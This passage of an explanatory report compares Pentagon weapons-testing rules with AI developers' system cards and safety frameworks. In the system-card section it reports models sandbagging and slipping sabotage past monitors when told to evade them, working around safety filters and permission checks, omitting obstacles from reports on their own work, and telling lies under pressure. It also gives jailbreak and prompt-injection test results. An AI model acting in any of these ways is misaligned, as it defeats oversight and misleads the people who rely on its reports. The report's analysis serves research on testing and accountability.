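| Standard methods for testing AI, and a joint strategy for risk and assurance (NSPM-11) | 3 October 2026 |
| Finish the assessment framework (section 1533) | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess all major AI systems (section 1533) | 1 January 2028 |

All but the last two deadlines have passed, and there is no public account of which tasks are complete. Tasks may have been completed without public notice, because the act requires reports and briefings to congressional committees, not to the public, and the testing methods go to White House officials for review before any publication. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues likewise found no public account of a committee on advanced AI that the act required by 1 April. The testing methods would matter most for reliability, since the memorandum's four definitions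 are of little use until agencies agree how to measure the qualities they describe.

The official who must lead the assessment team has a new title. In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the new term doesn't change any existing regulation, but that the office's website now names only two of its leaders.

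The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more detailed rules for the 2027 act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons and military AI would need human supervision, a means of stopping them, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that they work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss harms nobody and may involve no loss of performance, so the memorandum's definition of an incident could exclude it. Safety engineers value records of near misses, which are more common than accidents and often have the same causes.

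The House committee's looser version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. The two chambers still had differences to settle in early December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

### Civilian agencies and the release of new models

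The rules for civilian agencies focus on harm. After President Trump repealed President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued two new memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, according to GAO. One of them, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards and provide human oversight. If the system cannot meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver.

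A system that helps decide who receives disability benefits therefore needs an impact assessment, but NSPM-11 does not require one for a system that helps choose targets. The gap may narrow, because the memorandum's governance policy for national security systems is supposed to be as consistent with rules like M-25-21 as is "appropriate". How officials interpret that word will largely determine whether military AI needs impact assessments.

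In the same month as NSPM-11, the government also began to assess what harm a model could enable, as developers do before a release. Klare describes an executive order of 2 June under which the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily submit these models for government review before release, so that flaws can be repaired in time. A major reason for the order was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that it could help criminals break into sensitive systems. A more reliable model may be more dangerous in this respect, because its attacks would succeed more often.

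The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the scheme soon looked less voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

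The withdrawal came a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, and it worked because Anthropic could still cut off its customers' access. If it had given them their own copies with no way to disable them, it could not have withdrawn the models.

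## How the Pentagon tests weapons that use AI

Pentagon rules require engineers, military testers and senior officials to examine a weapon that picks its own targets before troops use it. The rules assign reliability and safety to different specialists and are far more detailed than the general policies on military AI, but they let each programme decide how often its weapon may attack the wrong target.

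Suppose a contractor is developing a drone that finds and destroys enemy tanks, using a camera and a model trained on pictures of vehicles.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's central policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. For example, a drone is semi-autonomous if the operator sends it against one particular tank formation, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank in a valley, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

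The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires weapons of both kinds to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it leaves undefined. Realistic tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the drone can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or prompt its operator for more input.

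The directive defines failure broadly, with causes that include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. If an enemy disguises a bus as a tank and a drone destroys it, the weapon has failed, even if every part and line of code worked as designed. The worst result of a failure is an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. Programmes must reduce these to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Because the weapons must still meet their objectives, the directive implicitly allows some rate of error, but it does not specify what rate is acceptable.

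An autonomous weapon normally also needs two approvals from senior officials. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the test plans. Before fielding, a similar group checks the results, the training and the legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this approval process, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review, but not the testing.

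The review may be rare. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. One reason may be that a weapon's category depends on how the military intends to use it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The drone would need the review if the military intended it to attack without that decision.

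### The revision due in September 2026

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon had not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the memorandum also orders a review every year, the first fixed schedule the directive has had.

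Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would offset the risks if the new version compressed testing or limited operators' judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming allies or civilians, in the hope that the host country would then restrict American forces.

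The definitions also have gaps. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a particular tank formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. It is also unclear how the directive treats AI that plans operations or recommends targets, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. A frontier model that suggested a target to an officer would probably fall outside it. CSIS would treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

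The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines for career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but none for testing. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS) describes a defence bill in Congress that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. A statute would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite and the Barrier Removal Board could waive.

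### Developmental and operational testing

In the drone's first tests, called developmental tests, engineers from the contractor and the programme office check it against its technical specification, including how far the camera can see, how long the battery lasts and how many tanks the model finds in a set of pictures. Operational testing checks whether typical troops can carry out their mission with the drone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) calls for trained operators, equipment like what the factory will deliver, and realistic conditions, including extreme environments, cyberattacks and electronic interference.

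Testers then reach up to four verdicts. Effectiveness is whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the weapon. Suitability is whether the unit can keep using it in the field, which includes reliability, availability, maintenance, training and safety. Survivability is whether the weapon can avoid or withstand attack, and lethality is whether it does enough damage to its target. A drone that destroys most of the tanks it meets, but needs a specialist to recalibrate its camera after every flight, could be effective but unsuitable.

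Operational testers may reuse results from the contractor's tests, which saves time and money. They must first judge whether the data are good enough for their purpose and check whether later changes to the hardware or software have made the data out of date. An update to a learned model can change its output for any image, so this check may rule out much of the old data.

### Testing a model that learned from examples

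The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, and small changes in the input can alter them. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters (numbers adjusted during training), most of which have no straightforward meaning. Developers also change the models quickly. Testers therefore struggle to generalise from the situations they tested to others.

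The guidebook, written for developmental testers, recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing requirements they can test in practice, and supplementing physical trials with mathematical proof. The binding procedures for operational testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

The manual requires the drone's programme to describe the setting in which the drone will operate, in effect its domain of use. This might include the terrain, the seasons, and the tank models and decoys an enemy is likely to use. Testers must collect evidence across that whole domain and develop a rationale for how the system performs there. Together, the evidence and rationale come close to an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence.

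The data come in four sets:

- The developer trains the model on the training set.
- A validation set helps the developer adjust the training.
- A test set, which developers and testers share, shows what the finished model can and cannot do.
- An independent test set contains none of the earlier examples, and testers keep it from the developer.

The independent set prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. It must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. For the drone, unfamiliar examples might be tanks under snow or a tank type that entered service after the model was trained. A model that does well on the shared test set and badly on the independent one has probably been fitted too closely to the developer's pictures to recognise tanks reliably in others.

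Two short documents accompany the tests. A data card records a data set's origin, how people labelled it and its intended use. A model card describes the model's capabilities, limitations and measured performance. An officer who wants to move the drone from a desert to a forest could check them to see whether anyone has tested it there.

The programme must also plan its measures, which include accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of the model's judgements that are correct. Precision is the share of the objects it calls tanks that are tanks, and recall is the share of real tanks it finds. Suppose the drone sees 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks. It identifies 95 of the tanks but also labels 95 other vehicles as tanks. Its accuracy is 99%, the same as that of a model that never identified a tank. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is only 50%, so half of its attacks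 would hit the wrong vehicle.

Good test results for the model don't guarantee that the drone will perform well. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the drone's small computer, which can change its behaviour, so the manual requires tests of the complete system, including its users. Testers measure how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They also examine whether users can predict its actions and react in time when it behaves unexpectedly. For the drone, this includes testing whether a tired operator watching several screens notices that it has selected a bus as a target.

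After fielding, the programme has to watch for drift, a change in the incoming data that can degrade the model's performance, and set criteria that trigger new tests. Testers support ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version. Under the Department of Defense directive, any change after initial operational testing must undergo "appropriate" checks to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. A major change to the system's operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, may require operational testing of the whole system again. But retraining could change which vehicles the drone classifies as tanks without changing those states. Officials would then decide how much retesting is appropriate.

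The directive also requires tests to verify that the weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly, so that developers can correct bad behaviour or respond to new data. Each such change weakens the evidence from earlier trials, as does the 30-day target for new frontier models.

The biggest limit of the Department of Defense manual is that it does not cover generative AI, the kind that includes Claude and ChatGPT, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department has promised to update the manual once test procedures for them mature. The developmental guidebook also leaves generative AI to later editions. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about the use of a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing of such a weapon, but testers would lack the detailed procedures they have for the tank detector.

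Testers could also have trouble getting the access the manual calls for. It directs them to help write contracts that give them the developer's training data and the model's trained parameters. A drone maker may agree to this, but a frontier AI developer might refuse because its model's parameters are among its most valuable secrets.

### Who sets the pass mark

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but neither it nor the manual specifies a minimum accuracy, a maximum rate of unintended engagements or a required level of statistical confidence. Under the manual, developers retrain the model until it meets the programme's performance requirements, so the service that wants the drone largely decides how well it must perform.

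This makes sense because a missile interceptor that must react in seconds and a supply vehicle should not have the same pass mark. Even for one drone, the acceptable error rate differs between an empty desert and a city. But the service also wants its weapon on time, and it can settle for 90% reliability at 80% confidence, which takes only 16 trials without a failure, instead of a stricter standard that takes hundreds. Central rules determine which questions the programme must answer and who must approve the answers, but a programme under pressure can still choose the easier test.

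### The risk matrix for accidents

Safety engineers use a different method, for which the Pentagon does have a common scale. Under the system safety standard MIL-STD-882E, they list the hazards and rate each one by the severity and probability of the mishap it could cause.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
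| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, while a critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause someone to miss a day of work. Programmes may adapt this scale only with formal approval.

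The rating determines who may accept the risk that remains after engineers have reduced it. Only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept a serious risk, and the manager of an individual programme can accept a medium or low one. For high and serious risks, a representative of the future users must formally agree. Decisions about the largest risks therefore go to people further from the programme's deadlines, though the programme manager can still accept the risk of a catastrophic mishap if the mishap is improbable enough.

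The standard grades software by how much control it has rather than how likely it is to fail. The following table applies the grades to the drone, for mishaps that could kill someone.

| Degree of control | What the drone's software does | Safety work required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Attacks, with no chance for anyone to intervene in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth |
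| Semi-autonomous | Attacks, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues a command that a person or another system must complete | The same, except for the code |
| Influential | Gives information that an operator may use in a decision | Analyse requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Records video for training | None |

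Safety engineers and Directive 3000.09 use "semi-autonomous" differently. If a drone attacks by itself but an operator can abort the attack with a button, safety engineers call it semi-autonomous, while the directive classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The abort button does not reduce the required safety work.

A learned model fits the top two rows badly. Engineers can read the code that runs a neural network, but the code does not show which shapes the network will classify as a tank. That depends on the parameters, which people cannot readily interpret. If engineers do not complete the work required for the top grade, the standard treats the software's contribution to risk as high. A programme could then ask the service's top acquisition official to accept the risk. Accepting it makes that official responsible for the risk but does not make the drone safer.

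### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, did very well at its mission during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 but still killed people on its own side. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects, and it can fire automatically while its crew supervises.

In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. In a second incident, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar, but nobody died. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

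In a January 2005 report, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot had engaged nine, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. If all nine count as successes, the zero-failure formula supports a claim of about 84% reliability at 80% confidence. The engagements were useful evidence about missile defence, but not about how often Patriot would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

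Friendly aircraft gave it far more opportunities to make a mistake. The task force counted about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft and 60 Patriot deployments, and concluded that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If every sortie had passed every battery once, there would have been

41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000 observations.

Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake was one in a million per observation. The expected number of mistakes is the number of observations multiplied by that chance, or about 2.5. If the observations were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be

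1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,460,000 ≈ 91%.

No aircraft flew past all 60 batteries, so this count of pairs is too high, but a radar may observe the same aircraft many times during one flight. Those observations are not independent, because an aircraft with a broken identification transponder may look hostile every time. Errors would then cluster on a few flights. For the same average number of errors, this clustering lowers the chance that any occur. Still, a mistake that almost never happens on a single observation can be likely over a whole war.

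A mishap's level in the risk matrix also depends on the unit of probability. A probability of less than one in a million usually counts as improbable, which would make even a fatal mishap a medium risk. But the standard's descriptions refer to the life of an item or a fleet, not to a single observation. At one mistake per million observations, a battery that observed all 41,000 sorties would have about a 4% chance of a fatal mistake in that war alone. On the standard's example scale, 4% is "probable", which makes the risk high. An engineer who used the figure for a single observation would send the decision to the programme manager instead of the service's top acquisition official.

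Testing could not have shown that the error rate was low enough. For the expected number of mistakes to be one in 100 wars of this size, the rate would have to be about one in 246 million observations. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 740 million independent observations without a mistake. Engineers instead have to find the ways a mistake could happen and block them, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

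The task force found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, a weakness that training exercises had already exposed. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars, which might have shown that an approaching object was a returning jet. Crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, when there is little time to question an alarm, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one engagement in five was a mistake. Like the tank detector that was 99% accurate, the system had a very low error rate per observation but poor precision.

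The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would help only if they had better information and time to use it. Under today's directive, the deaths would count as unintended engagements, which realistic testing would have to address. But a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt from senior review, because an operator supervises it and its intended targets are objects.

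### The cuts to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in the 1980s because, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), it feared that the armed services were not testing their weapons adequately. The services run the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for the programmes it oversees and gives an independent opinion of the results.

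In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he also expected to save $300 million a year.

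Former officials disagreed about the likely damage from the cuts. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), some expected weaker second opinions but thought safety might not suffer, since the services would go on testing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, others said the cuts might get weapons to troops faster but sacrifice critical independent oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the campaign group POGO, reported that the office planned to oversee 152 programmes, down from 251 a year earlier. The office dropped the Army's new rifle, although malfunctions in an earlier Army rifle had helped prompt the office's creation.

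Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined the effects a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found large cuts among the staff who assess individual weapons, and less capacity to oversee the 173 programmes then on the office's list. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". This supports the critics' argument about capacity, but does not show that a defective weapon has reached troops because of the cuts. Such a case could take years to emerge.

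Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes, but few were on its oversight list by February 2026. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whether or not DOT&E oversees a programme. But if the tank-hunting drone were not on the list, the service that wanted it would run the tests without needing DOT&E to approve its plan.

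AI also gives the office more to do. DOT&E issued Manual 5000.101 less than six months before the cuts, and extending it to generative AI would require new test methods. The directive makes the office responsible for setting standards for collecting data after fielding and for retesting changed systems, which will take more work if models change every few months.

The *2025 Annual Report*, which DOT&E sent to Congress on 13 March 2026, covers fiscal 2025 and calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities so that the Pentagon can credibly assess weapons that depend on AI and other new technologies (DOT&E, 2026).

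## What AI companies call safe when they release a model

The Pentagon has no detailed procedures yet for testing generative AI, so most of the public evidence about a frontier model comes from the company that made it. Developers publish this evidence in a system card, which describes their tests of the model and the safeguards they have added. Most of the tests assess what harm somebody could do with the model's help, or what harm the model might do without anyone asking for it.

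### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model's release on 3 September, opens with seven points about safety. The table gives the main results, most of which compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Finding | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Astra could do serious damage in cyberattacks | Assessment against OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step |
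| It resists jailbreaks better | Attack prompts about biology, violence and hacking | It refused more often than Sol |
| It resists prompt injection better | Automated attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads | It resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| It handles dangerous requests better | Difficult conversations based on real use | It did as well as Sol or better, with fewer needless refusals |
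| It is better aligned | A simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks | It drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour |
| It is more careful on a computer | Realistic browsing and office work | It was less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls |
| It is harder to monitor | Tests in which OpenAI told it to evade its monitors | It underperformed on purpose without detection, and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors |

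OpenAI treats the result in the top row as a sign of danger, and many of the safeguards exist because of it. A military cyber unit might see the same result as a reason to use the model.

OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the released product's protective filters, to measure how well the model resists attack on its own. Attacker programs wrote the prompts, and half came from a program not used in Astra's training. The gap between Astra and Sol probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, which were therefore bound to score badly. In a harder test, the attacker could study each answer and try again, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Zero-failure reliability tests use the same criterion, but their formula, Rⁿ, assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker that learns from each refusal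 may get through sooner than the formula predicts.

The prompt injection result shows how much the number of attempts matters. Resisting 99.79% of attacks means about one in 476 succeeds, compared with one in 27 before. If attacks were independent and as effective as those in the test, an agent facing 330 of them would have only an even chance of resisting them all, since 0.9979³³⁰ is about 0.5.

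Results on honesty were mixed for both companies. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November with the next version of Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the independent writer Zvi Mowshowitz, relays OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model that was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task but, under pressure, more likely to tell a lie it judged harmless. It also declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user, since a student may prefer a guess but a pharmacist would usually rather have no answer than a wrong one.

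### What an acceptance test would also need

Suppose an air force wants Astra to read maintenance logs and list the aircraft that should not fly. Its testers would need several things that OpenAI's seven points do not supply:

- How often the model misses an unfit aircraft, and how often it grounds a sound one. None of the seven points gives a failure rate for a stated task in a stated setting.
- Logs in the proportions the air force sees. OpenAI built its tests of harmful requests around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.
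- A pass mark fixed in advance. A model can beat GPT-5.6 Sol and still not be good enough, or lose to it and be perfectly adequate.
- Trials of the complete system, including its filters and the mechanics who will act on the list.
- The same answer when someone submits the same log again.

Some published results come closer to what the testers want. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. But on 22 September it corrected the scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. A hospital relying on the original scores would have had the wrong figures for almost three weeks.

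Anthropic gives something like a failure rate from real work. When its staff used Mythos 5.1, the model sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. The unit matters, as it did for Patriot's mistakes, because one job can take many responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the events were independent, a job of 1,000 responses would have a 9.5% chance of at least one such workaround.

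Buyers also need to know which model they are testing. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send queries flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged by the biology safeguards to Opus 5. A military hospital that asked about nerve agents might get some answers from Fable and others from Opus, so testing Fable alone would not cover them all. Anthropic says it tests its models against its standards for "safety, security, and reliability", but for details it refers readers to the system card's safety results.

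One outside test did work much like an acceptance test, though it measured refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release. The most important finding in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is that an early variant, with its biological filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection. The testers had a named task and a clear definition of failure, and they retested after the repair, which is the procedure an air force would want for its maintenance logs.

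### The frameworks behind the cards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that names dangerous capabilities, sets a level at which each becomes a serious concern, and calls for stronger safeguards at that level.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release. Critical capability requires safeguards during development as well, so OpenAI encrypted GPT-6.2 Astra's files, monitored the model's work inside the company and made it pass an alignment test before wider internal use. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for self-improvement.

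OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a single death or a loss of $10 million is enough to count as catastrophic. If a model caused one fatal crash a year, the harm would be catastrophic under the Pentagon's standard but far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI has other policies for smaller harms, but they do not set a tolerable number of crashes.

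Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

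The CB-2 decision shows how much judgement these thresholds involve. For version 5.2, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours for difficult scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. On that task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have met the threshold. An acceptance criterion would specify that score before the test began.

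Anthropic also grades its conclusions in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes through eight claims about misalignment, some of which it calls "unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely". After incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". MIL-STD-882E uses words too, but it offers a number for each, so engineers who disagree about what is "improbable" can measure the difference. The *Risk Report* also lists changes to two thresholds, for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A threshold that a company can revise is not an acceptance criterion, though the company may have good reasons to revise it as it learns more.

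The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The framework takes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. Google sets an alert threshold below each level to leave time to prepare. When a model reaches a critical level, Google strengthens security against theft of the model and, before releasing it, reviews the case that its safeguards are adequate.

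OpenAI's Model Spec describes how a model should treat ordinary requests, which none of these frameworks does. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness the foundation. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value and normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. A commander would welcome the emphasis on faithfulness, which resembles what NSPM-11 calls "steerable", but might object to OpenAI setting the boundaries. OpenAI also expects more capable models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That is sensible for a general assistant, but it makes testing harder because testers have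 no specification to compare the judgement with.

### Why developers look for the worst case

If a model has no fixed domain of use, its developer cannot know what mix of requests it will receive. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 for programming, finance, scientific research, hardware design and robotics, among other things. An average failure rate across all these uses would not describe how often the model fails for any particular customer.

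A worst-case test avoids this difficulty. If experts with plenty of time and no safeguards in their way cannot get useful help from a model with a biological weapon, an amateur probably can't either, regardless of what other customers ask about. The developer can therefore learn something about every user by testing one ability. Companies test versions without safeguards because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version for this purpose.

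Scale matters too. If a model receives a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million, it fails 1,000 times a day. Wrong dates and clumsy translations would do little harm, but one workable recipe for a pathogen could do more damage than all the other failures combined. A developer with limited time therefore has good reason to work on preventing the pathogen recipe first.

This approach leaves customers to find out for themselves how often the model makes mistakes in their work. They know the work better than the developer does, but they cannot examine the training data and usually cannot stop the developer from replacing the model.

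### The criticism by Khlaaf and West

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies have changed what safety means and that this has weakened protection.

Khlaaf and West start from risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society is willing to bear. Analysts of nuclear systems developed such thresholds during the Cold War, and engineers now judge defence and other safety-critical systems against them. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal in 1986 that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people living near the reactor, should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI. Khlaaf and West contend that companies and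 AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own tolerances, shaped by talk of an arms race and by speculative threats to human existence. As a result, they argue, terms such as "safety" lose their engineering meaning, and general models can enter military systems without meeting the standard that applies to the rest of those systems. They want these models to meet the existing thresholds, and they want the acceptable level of harm to be decided through democratic deliberation, not by companies.

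The frameworks contain evidence for this. The companies wrote the thresholds, test their own models against them and can revise them. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But the events of 2026 make it less clear that the companies are the ones lowering the standard. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, while Anthropic called its model too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

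Defenders of the companies' approach can reply that the old thresholds presuppose known ways of failing. Engineers can list the pumps and valves in a reactor, estimate from experience how often each breaks, and combine the figures. They have no such record for a terrorist who persuades a chatbot to help, because the probability depends on how determined the terrorist is and what other help is available. The risk from a model that pursues unintended aims is even harder to estimate, because the model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. MIL-STD-882E is little help with misuse, because it deals mainly with accidents. Even nuclear regulators handle sabotage separately from accidents, by describing an attacking force and requiring the plant to withstand it. This requirement is closer to a capability threshold than to a failure rate.

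This reply justifies adding new tests when a company releases a model to the public, but not dropping the old ones when somebody builds the model into a weapon. A targeting system can fail in well-known ways, by picking the wrong target, missing the right one or answering too late. Testers can count all of these failures, whereas a finding that a model falls short of CB-2 is no evidence about whether it can tell a bus from a troop carrier. Khlaaf and West therefore have the stronger argument for that use.

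### Whether safe behaviour carries over to new settings

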